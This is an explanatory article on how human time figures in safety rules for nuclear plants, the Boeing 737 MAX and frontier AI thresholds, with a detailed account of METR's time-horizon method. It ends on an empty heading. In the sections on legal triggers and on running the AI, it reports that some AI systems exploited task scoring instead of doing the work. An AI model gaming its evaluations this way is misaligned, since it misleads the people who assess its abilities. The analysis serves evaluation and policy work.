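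The time allowed to operators could be 7, 10, 14 or 30 minutes for essentially the same accident, the break of a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor system. Lee and colleagues, who work for the Korean engineering company KEPCO E&C, report that several Korean plants class this break among the common events, for which the formula gives 7 minutes with one manipulation. The American design on which those plants are based puts it in the middle row, for which the formula gives 14. The NRC had nevertheless allowed that design to count on an operator after 10 minutes, while the Korean safety analyses assumed 30. Lee and colleagues consider 30 too pessimistic, because assuming a longer wait for the operator makes the calculated accident worse and reduces the plant's calculated safety margin.

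The formula's times are deliberately longer than a typical crew would need. According to Lee and colleagues, they come from simulator measurements made in the 1980s and are set at a 95% level, so about one response in twenty would take longer. According to a summary of an earlier edition in GlobalSpec's catalogue of technical standards, the times are the minimum that a design must allow before it can rely on an operator. They are not meant as targets for procedures or training.

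Even a cautious time estimate is hard to defend if outsiders cannot see the measurements behind it. *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), by the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, says the committee advised in 1995 against using the standard to decide which actions to automate, because it could not review the technical basis. That concern was still unresolved in 2000. The organisers of the fire panel also decided against using the standard's figures, which they thought were too broad, probably too cautious for most actions in a fire, and not clearly enough justified.

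The American Nuclear Society replaced the 1994 edition with *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which it reaffirmed in October 2024. The new edition's stated scope includes methods for validating and tracking the times as well as calculating them, which brings it closer to the approach in NUREG-1852.

### "Immediate" action on the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft designers make the same comparison when they rely on pilots to deal with a failure, but the time may be only seconds. On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots had to be ready to correct software called MCAS. It pushed the nose down when either of two sensors showed the aircraft flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. It did this by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose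 down again five seconds later.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces how Boeing came to rely on pilots responding quickly. Flight-test guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the force a pilot has to apply to the controls after a change or a failure treated high forces as brief, because "the pilot will take immediate action" to reduce them. Boeing used this assumption for flight controls on all its models. It also assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabilizer, and that trained crews would follow the procedure they had memorised for it.

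These assumptions affected how carefully Boeing had to guard against the failure. Manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a worse rating brings stricter design requirements. Because Boeing expected pilots to step in promptly, it rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the category for failures that make an aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's workload.

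Boeing tested the assumption on pilots in a simulator. The engineers moved the simulated stabilizer as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this. In a real aircraft, the faulty sensor would also make the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and trigger alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed.

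Three crews faced that combination in real flights. The first, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, countered several nose-down movements before the captain cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The crew also went through three checklists and landed safely. On the same aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times over about six minutes but did not fully correct the last few movements. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines captain first countered MCAS about 12 seconds after it started to act, but only partly. The crew then cut the power, but they had to keep pulling on the column because the stabilizer was still forcing the nose down. The flight data suggest that the power was back on shortly before the crash, when MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

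All three crews reacted, and the Ethiopian crew found the switches that Boeing expected pilots to use, but none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. Simultaneous alerts add to pilots' workload and make it harder to tell which procedure to follow. Research cited by the board found that they can delay a response or lead pilots to deal with the wrong problem first. The board saw a similar difficulty in the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

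By the NRC's standards for fires, Boeing's simulator test would have been a poor demonstration. A nuclear plant is supposed to simulate the whole emergency as far as it safely can, including the other alarms and duties that compete for the crew's attention. It also has to add time for slower crews and for whatever the test left out. The guidance that the NTSB quotes does not define "immediate" in seconds, so there is no figure to add a margin to. The comparison is a little unfair to Boeing, because a pilot fighting the controls cannot have ten spare minutes, and doubling a very short time might rule out any reliance on pilots. But if the time required, with its margin, exceeds the time available, the designer has to make the failure less likely or less dangerous.

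### What the FAA changed

The FAA first responded to the Lion Air crash by ordering a revision of the flight manual in November 2018, nine days after the crash. The revision described the effects of a faulty sensor and added instructions to cut the power to the stabilizer and leave it off. It did not give pilots more time to act. By the time the Ethiopian crew cut the stabilizer's power four months later, the aircraft was already badly out of balance.

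After that crash the FAA grounded the 737 MAX and identified aspects of the design for Boeing to address (FAA, 2021). Boeing revised the software to add more layers of protection, and the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

The NTSB had also asked for changes beyond this one aircraft, in seven recommendations issued in September 2019. It wanted the FAA to make manufacturers of all large airliners recheck any safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time considering every alert that might accompany the failure. It also asked for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and for tested methods of checking assumptions about how pilots respond. The FAA already knew such methods were lacking, because a study it carried out with the industry in 2002 had found no way to estimate how likely pilots were to make mistakes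 with a particular design.

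## Human time in the rules for frontier AI models

Rules for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, use human time to show how hard a job a model can do or how fast the technology is improving, whereas rules for cars, reactors and aircraft use it to decide how quickly a person or system must respond. The companies that build frontier models wrote most of the AI rules. These rules use three units: the hours a task takes a skilled person, equivalence to a worker such as a newly hired researcher, and the compression of calendar time, as when two years of progress take only one.

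Task length, employee replacement and the pace of progress can't be converted into one another. A full-time job is about 2,000 hours a year, but a model that could finish a single 2,000-hour project might still be a poor substitute for an employee who has to work out what matters from week to week. A model could also take over a job made up of twenty-minute support calls and do very badly at anything that takes a day. And the pace of progress could double without any model replacing anyone, if AI tools made every researcher more productive.

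### From hours to workers

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, included a benchmark of "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours" to test how well a model could work on its own. This range set the length of the tasks but did not determine which tasks to use. When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year, it disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder tasks named in the policy with others that it thought tested the same level better. It conceded that one could read the policy as requiring a formal amendment for that change.

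The next version, from October 2024, included a threshold for AI research. According to the summary in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic split these criteria into two levels.

Nobody can time a model against a whole job as they can against a task, so Anthropic had to ask people. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not match an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". For the later Claude Mythos Preview, it surveyed 18 of its researchers. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level colleague. Four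 more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents.

Five people out of 18 is a weak basis for a safety decision. METR (2026) made the same criticism of a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It thought the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's research had also shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

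Developers still use human time as evidence of what their models can do. The system card for Mythos Preview, the safety document that accompanies the model, records that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. OpenAI similarly reports its agents' success rates on tasks of two to four and four to eight hours, but no rule takes effect when those rates reach a certain level.

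### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, sets a threshold for automated research that can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute" for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress in overall capabilities, it must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

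Because AI progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly growth. If some measure of capability normally grows by a factor of g each year, then at r times the normal rate it grows by:

yearly growth = g^r

In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined factor of 9. At double that rate, the factor is 9², or 81. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) estimated growth of about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so reaching the threshold then meant growth of roughly 1,000-fold in a year.

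One could also express the doubling in human hours, although the policy doesn't. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports METR's current estimate that the best systems' 50% time horizons double about every 129 days. At that pace horizons grow about 7-fold in a year, and at twice the pace they would grow about 50-fold.

Faster researchers don't necessarily mean faster progress. Anthropic's February 2026 wording left it unclear whether the speed of researchers or the speed of progress had to double, and in April the company clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. Suppose that half of a year-long project is people's work and the other half is waiting for experiments to run. Doubling the speed of the people cuts the project from twelve months to nine, which makes progress only a third faster. Even if the people's work took no time at all, progress would only be twice as fast. Infobae's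 *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures that each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to September 2026 as in 2024, but nobody thinks the company's models are improving 45 times as fast.

Two other developers use the same units. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the "High" threshold compares the model to an assistant, and the "Critical" threshold includes a fivefold compression of calendar time, so that a year of progress would take about ten weeks. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers both automation and acceleration but gives no figure for the acceleration.

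| Threshold | Unit | What would count as crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Hours | Completing tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Worker | Automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher |
| Anthropic, July 2026, first route | Worker | Replacing all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost |
| Anthropic, July 2026, second route | Calendar time | Two years of progress in one, plausibly due in large part to automation |
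| OpenAI, 2025, "High" | Worker | Help equal to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, 2025, "Critical" | Worker or calendar time | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, 2025, automation | Worker | Automating any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost |
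| Google DeepMind, 2025, acceleration | Calendar time | AI progress substantially faster than in the past, thanks to AI |

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's doubling threshold got its first serious test in autumn 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied the company's internal data to find out how far AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. With the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, those rates would give growth of about 17-fold and 729-fold a year.

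The main evidence METR could publish was the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Anthropic combines these scores into a single index, adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. METR estimated that since October 2025 this index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores included those of three internal models more capable than any released. According to the blog thezvi, adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so outsiders with only the public models would have seen a smaller speed-up.

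METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the index to speed up. In about 15 interviews and in internal surveys, staff described large gains from using AI, mostly from Claude helping human researchers rather than doing research alone. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025 but could not explain why it lasted.

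Anthropic grades the role of AI in each area of its research, from no involvement to full autonomy. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it.

The public cannot check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. McCandlish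 also agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known objection to the test scores. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had not relied mainly on the scores, which were just the part of the evidence that Anthropic had left unredacted. That is a fair account of METR's reasoning, but readers have to trust evidence they cannot see. METR also mentions a possible bias in its assessment, because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's recent speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models.

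### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The unredacted version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true factor exceeded two.

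METR examined the private figures and found that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving a personal reading of the October assessment, thought the company had now crossed it.

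The disagreement is partly about the baseline. Anthropic's policy requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI, and also at twice the rate it would expect today without such help. Suppose that progress is now 2.0 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. If the contributions add up, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. Twice that is 2.4, so a measured rate of 2.0 would not meet the second requirement. This arithmetic is rough, and 2.4 would be too high if AI was already helping before October 2025, because progress without it would then have been slower than the old rate suggests. But someone could accept METR's central estimate and still reasonably deny that Anthropic had met its own definition.

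Anthropic settled the matter for itself within a week, by relying on forecasts. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows the wording of its prospectus through three versions:

- On 26 October Anthropic told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November it said it had failed to notice one in time in the past, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
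- On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

The last of these does not contradict the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, in which Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The policy lets the company count progress it expects as well as progress it has observed. This is reasonable because by the time a faster trend shows up in test scores, the research behind the models tested is already finished. But Anthropic has not published its forecast, so nobody outside the company can check it. It has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

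The declaration also has limited consequences. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold calls for security and monitoring work the company had already planned, and for tests of its safeguards that find more weaknesses than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic must also get an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Read literally, a company that has met the threshold only because of what it expects may not yet have such a model.

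On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. He also asked Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original training date or can see when training starts, and that the October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. These waiting periods are also calendar times, but they limit what a company does after it builds a model rather than measure what the model can do.

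### Public bodies

Governments use human task length to describe AI, but so far have not tied obligations to it. The International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, gives policymakers a shared account of the evidence. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) summarises an update to the report and cites a study in which the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete half the time rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August. It does not propose a task length that should trigger action.

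The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, uses human time in much the same way. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete unaided, measured by the time an expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. Ministers can use this estimate to see how quickly the threat is growing, but a developer whose model can do a ten-hour task has no resulting obligations to the institute.

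In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the national standards institute, leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so it contains no threshold based on human time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to define levels of serious risk in terms of what their models can do, and to say how they will respond at each level. The companies choose the levels, so one could set a threshold in human hours and another in test scores, and both could comply.

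### What the laws count instead

No enacted law appears to set a threshold in hours of human work. The EU uses a compute threshold, and so does the other main example, California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could cause: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

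SB 53 could still give a company's threshold some legal force, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company put a limit of 40 human hours in that framework, ignoring the limit could break the law. Anthropic avoids this for its Responsible Scaling Policy by handling such legal requirements in separate documents. Its November declaration had legal weight for a different reason, because it appeared in a prospectus and a company can be liable for false statements there. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website, so the public learned of the company's most consequential safety finding up to then from a document for investors.

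In early December 2026, Congress was considering three main proposals for frontier AI, according to the news site Transformer's article that month, "The strongest AI bills yet". All three would set up government evaluations and let officials block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. In Transformer's account, none of them has a trigger measured in human hours. A limit on growth would still need a measure of capability, and its enforcers would face the same arguments about baselines that METR and Anthropic had.

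### Human hours as a legal trigger

The dispute at Anthropic is a good argument for using hours. A threshold of "forty hours of skilled work" applies to the model itself, so a regulator could test a released model without eleven weeks of access to confidential data. It wouldn't need to know how fast the company was improving two years earlier, or how much of the improvement came from AI. A threshold in hours also applies the same standard to every company. Under a threshold based on acceleration, a weak developer that is catching up quickly could exceed the limit while a much stronger one improving at a steady pace did not.

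The tests become unreliable at the long task lengths where a regulator would most need them. METR can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the system had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. A developer with a commercial reason to stay below a legal limit might also test its model half-heartedly.

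Lawmakers would struggle to keep any number current. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons double every 129 days, they grow about 19-fold in that time. If the best model in a line could manage only 25-minute tasks when the law passed, its successors would reach an eight-hour threshold by the time those measures started. A regulator could update the figure more easily than a legislature, but developers planning a training run would then be less sure which rules would apply when it ended, whereas with a compute threshold they know before they start.

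The most basic objection is that hours measure difficulty, while the law is concerned with harm. Being able to do a month of bookkeeping doesn't make a model dangerous, but being able to give a poisoner the right advice in ten minutes might. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons accordingly don't mention time and depend instead on whether a model would significantly help people with basic technical training, or stand in for one of the few leading specialists. Hours make more sense for automated research, where the concern is how much work a company can hand over to machines, but even there they are better suited to triggering a closer inspection than an outright ban.

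### OpenAI's proposal to measure prediction

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that does not use human time. Two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that month in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

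Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and assigns a probability to each piece before seeing it. For N pieces with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

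Measuring perplexity has advantages for a regulator. The test needs only text that the model hasn't seen, so nobody has to pay professionals to spend a month on a task. It doesn't run out of difficult material at 16 hours, and the score changes smoothly as models improve. But a legislator would struggle to interpret a fall in perplexity from 4.0 to 3.8, and someone would still have to work out what a model with that score could do.

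Anthropic replied on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". Jared Kaplan, another of its co-founders, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected the measure to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. This training can make a model much better at finishing long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so under a limit on perplexity alone, a company could keep extending the length of the jobs its models can do while its official score stayed the same.

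## How human times are measured and turned into a time horizon

Most of the figures in hours quoted for frontier AI trace back to METR, which times people on a set of tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each system's chance of success to the human time. METR could reasonably have made different choices at every stage, and some of those could move a system across a threshold.

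### Tasks that a stranger can do

For their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Most of the rest come from a collection called HCAST and take from one minute to 30 hours. Seven are the eight-hour research problems of RE-Bench. One nine-minute task is to find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to take a program that tests trading strategies and rewrite parts of it to run on a graphics processor, aiming to make the program 30 times faster.

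METR needs each task to be self-contained, so that someone who has never seen the project can work from the written instructions. Each task must also produce a result that a computer can score, because a single evaluation now involves about a thousand runs. Some tasks are pass or fail. On others the AI earns a score, and METR counts the run as a success if the score reaches the target the baseliners were aiming for.

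Kwa explained in a January 2026 note for METR that its staff mostly build tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two. They try to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but Kwa accepts that choosing tasks this way could still bias the comparison.

### From attempts to a task length

METR generally gives baseliners the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to finish the tasks as quickly as possible. If a baseliner could ask a colleague for help and the AI could not, the recorded time would be for an easier task than the one the AI attempted. Baseliners have little reason to hurry if they are paid only by the hour, but paying for results gives them a reason to abandon hard tasks, which the pay scheme in the 2025 paper encouraged.

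Suppose four people try a task. Three finish, in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, and the fourth gives up after two hours. METR drops the failed attempt and takes the geometric mean of the others (the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90), so it counts this as a 60-minute task. But the fourth person would have needed more than two hours, and even counting that attempt as two hours would raise the geometric mean to 71 minutes.

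Survival analysis is a statistical method that can use such failures, and Kwa acknowledges that it would lengthen METR's task times. METR had fair reasons to distrust some of the failures, but leaving them all out makes the recorded times too short.

The averages also come from only a few attempts per task. In the 2025 data, 286 successful attempts covered about 82 of the longer tasks, or three to four per task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking the task for faults.

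### Running the AI

A language model can't do these tasks without a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns their results. METR tests scaffolds on a small practice set and fixes trivial problems, then runs the model on a separate, larger set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each system about eight times per task, and METR now runs each one six times. Each run has a limit on time and on how much text the model can process.

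Reviewers then look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the work, and change the scores where necessary. They also check whether the model reached its text limit, since too low a limit would understate its ability. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because software faults force METR to restart runs.

### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of the AI's successes and failures. It fits this formula to them:

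p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds on a task that takes people time t, and h is the AI's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. It equals one half when x is zero, which happens when t equals h. A computer searches for the values of h and β that best fit the results.

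With natural logarithms, the formula has a simpler equivalent:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Suppose an AI system attempts five tasks at each of five lengths, six times each, which makes 30 runs per length.

| Human time | Successes out of 30 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 15 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 10 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 20% |

If a model's odds of success are 4 to 1 on 15-minute tasks, 2 to 1 on 30-minute tasks and even on one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon, h, is one hour. Its slope, β, is 1 because the odds halve each time the task length doubles. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, since an 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. For any slope, the 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/β). The four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found between the two horizons corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

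Real results never fit this neatly, and a curve with only two adjustable numbers can give an improved system a shorter horizon. Suppose the system's developer improves it so that it succeeds in 15 of the four-hour runs instead of 6, and nothing else changes. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter. The 50% horizon rises from 60 minutes to about 95, but the 80% horizon falls from 15 minutes to about 8. Kwa describes this flaw and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one. As long as the two-number curve is used, a rule based on the 80% horizon could let a developer improve its model and report a shorter horizon.

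On the same curve, the example system's 99% horizon would be 36 seconds, but METR doesn't report horizons at that level. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also need to be nearly free of mistakes. If mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect system couldn't succeed on more than 98% of them, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

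The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian found this to be wrong for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

### Error bars

METR's collection contains families of similar tasks, and a large family could dominate the result. Kwa and colleagues therefore divide each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

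To get error bars, the researchers repeat the whole calculation 10,000 times. Each time, they draw a new random sample from the existing task families, tasks and runs, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The confidence interval is the range that contains 95% of the resulting horizons. Kwa says these intervals have usually run from about half to twice the estimate.

Tasks that take humans the same time vary greatly in how hard they are for AI. If a collection happens to include tasks that are easy for AI, every system's horizon rises, so comparisons between systems are somewhat more reliable than any single figure. Even so, Kwa thinks it matters little whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

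### Whose hours they are

The formula depends only on the ratio between h and t, so if METR had hired people who took twice as long on every task, every AI system's horizon would be twice as long, even though the systems' abilities would be the same. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make the same repairs to METR's own code, so timing people who already know each project could shorten the horizons by much more than a factor of two.

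The choice of reference person can also affect the measured speed of progress. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to widely used software. Its time estimates are for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. Horizons doubled about every 70 days there, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The SWE-bench estimates were too short by contractors' standards, especially for the easiest repairs. This lowers the horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones, so progress looks faster than it was.

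### The baseliners' own horizon

METR's method gives the baseliners a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half when it treats each person's attempt as a run. In the 2025 data, baseliners succeeded in 95% of their attempts at tasks that take a few seconds, but in only 51% at longer ones.

Professionals can complete tasks that take longer than an hour and a half. Some of the failures reflect the pay scheme or missing expertise, and in a job these people would have had colleagues to ask and less freedom to give up. The figure is low mainly because METR treats people and AI differently. It bases a task's length only on the people who completed it successfully, but counts all of an AI system's failures in its success rate.

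A system with an eight-hour horizon should complete about half of METR's eight-hour tasks. By METR's own method, the average baseliner would complete fewer, but an employee who knows the project might finish the same work in a morning. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a system is as good as a person who works for eight hours. A legislator who wants a threshold to mean "as capable as a professional" would have to say which of these people to compare the system with, and whether that person's failures count.

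### When the tasks run out

Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. So the suite was becoming too easy for the best models by the time METR revised it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), announced in January, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

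METR attributes most of the changes in individual horizons to the new selection of tasks and to chance variation between runs. Its move to new evaluation software made a relatively small difference. So a reasonable revision of the suite made the measured trend about a fifth faster without any change in the models.

The extra tasks were an adequate test for only a few weeks. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little to limit the estimate from above, and the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artefact.

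METR's Ajeya Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

The upper limit is so loose because it depends on extending a curve past the longest tasks, where there are no results. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take four hours and an AI system succeeds on two-thirds of them, so its odds are 2 to 1. Its 50% horizon is eight hours if the curve's slope is 1, about seven hours if the slope is 1.3, and about eleven hours if it is 0.7.

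Errors in the human times make this worse by mixing easier and harder tasks at each recorded length, which flattens the curve. METR's March 2026 note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* suggests that correcting for these errors might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. That month, METR also corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves.

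In May, METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours when it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The warning applies to that suite of tasks, and METR could remove it only by using longer tasks.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR added such tasks in its update of 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), a tenfold increase in a year. The original paper's doubling time of 207 days, for models released between 2019 and early 2025, implied an increase of about 3.4 times a year.

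If time horizons kept growing at the new pace from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, they would reach a month of work, which METR counts as 167 working hours, around spring 2027. Kwa and colleagues' original trend pointed to mid-2029. They chose a month partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long, so a system that could handle a month-long task might be able to learn a project as a new employee does.

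The new tasks provide a somewhat different kind of measurement, because the lengths of the longest ones are estimates. According to Newsroom America, the update also includes more open-ended work, some of which requires judgment about AI research.

Estimated human times affect the best systems most, because a system's horizon depends on the task lengths at which it starts to fail, and the best systems start to fail on the longest tasks. A weak model's horizon comes mostly from short tasks with timed human baselines, while the horizon of a model that might cross a threshold depends increasingly on estimates. An evaluator can learn a new model's success rate on a month-long task fairly well by running it six times, but more runs won't correct an error in the estimate of how long the task takes a human.

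Kwa raised a further problem with horizons of months or years. METR's earlier tasks were all self-contained, but people rarely work on a project for months without talking to anyone. Kwa said the data could not show whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or do that person's job entirely alone, because METR had no tasks involving back-and-forth with a person. Regulators who set a threshold at several months of work would have to specify how much supervision the system may receive.

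### Witkin's criticism

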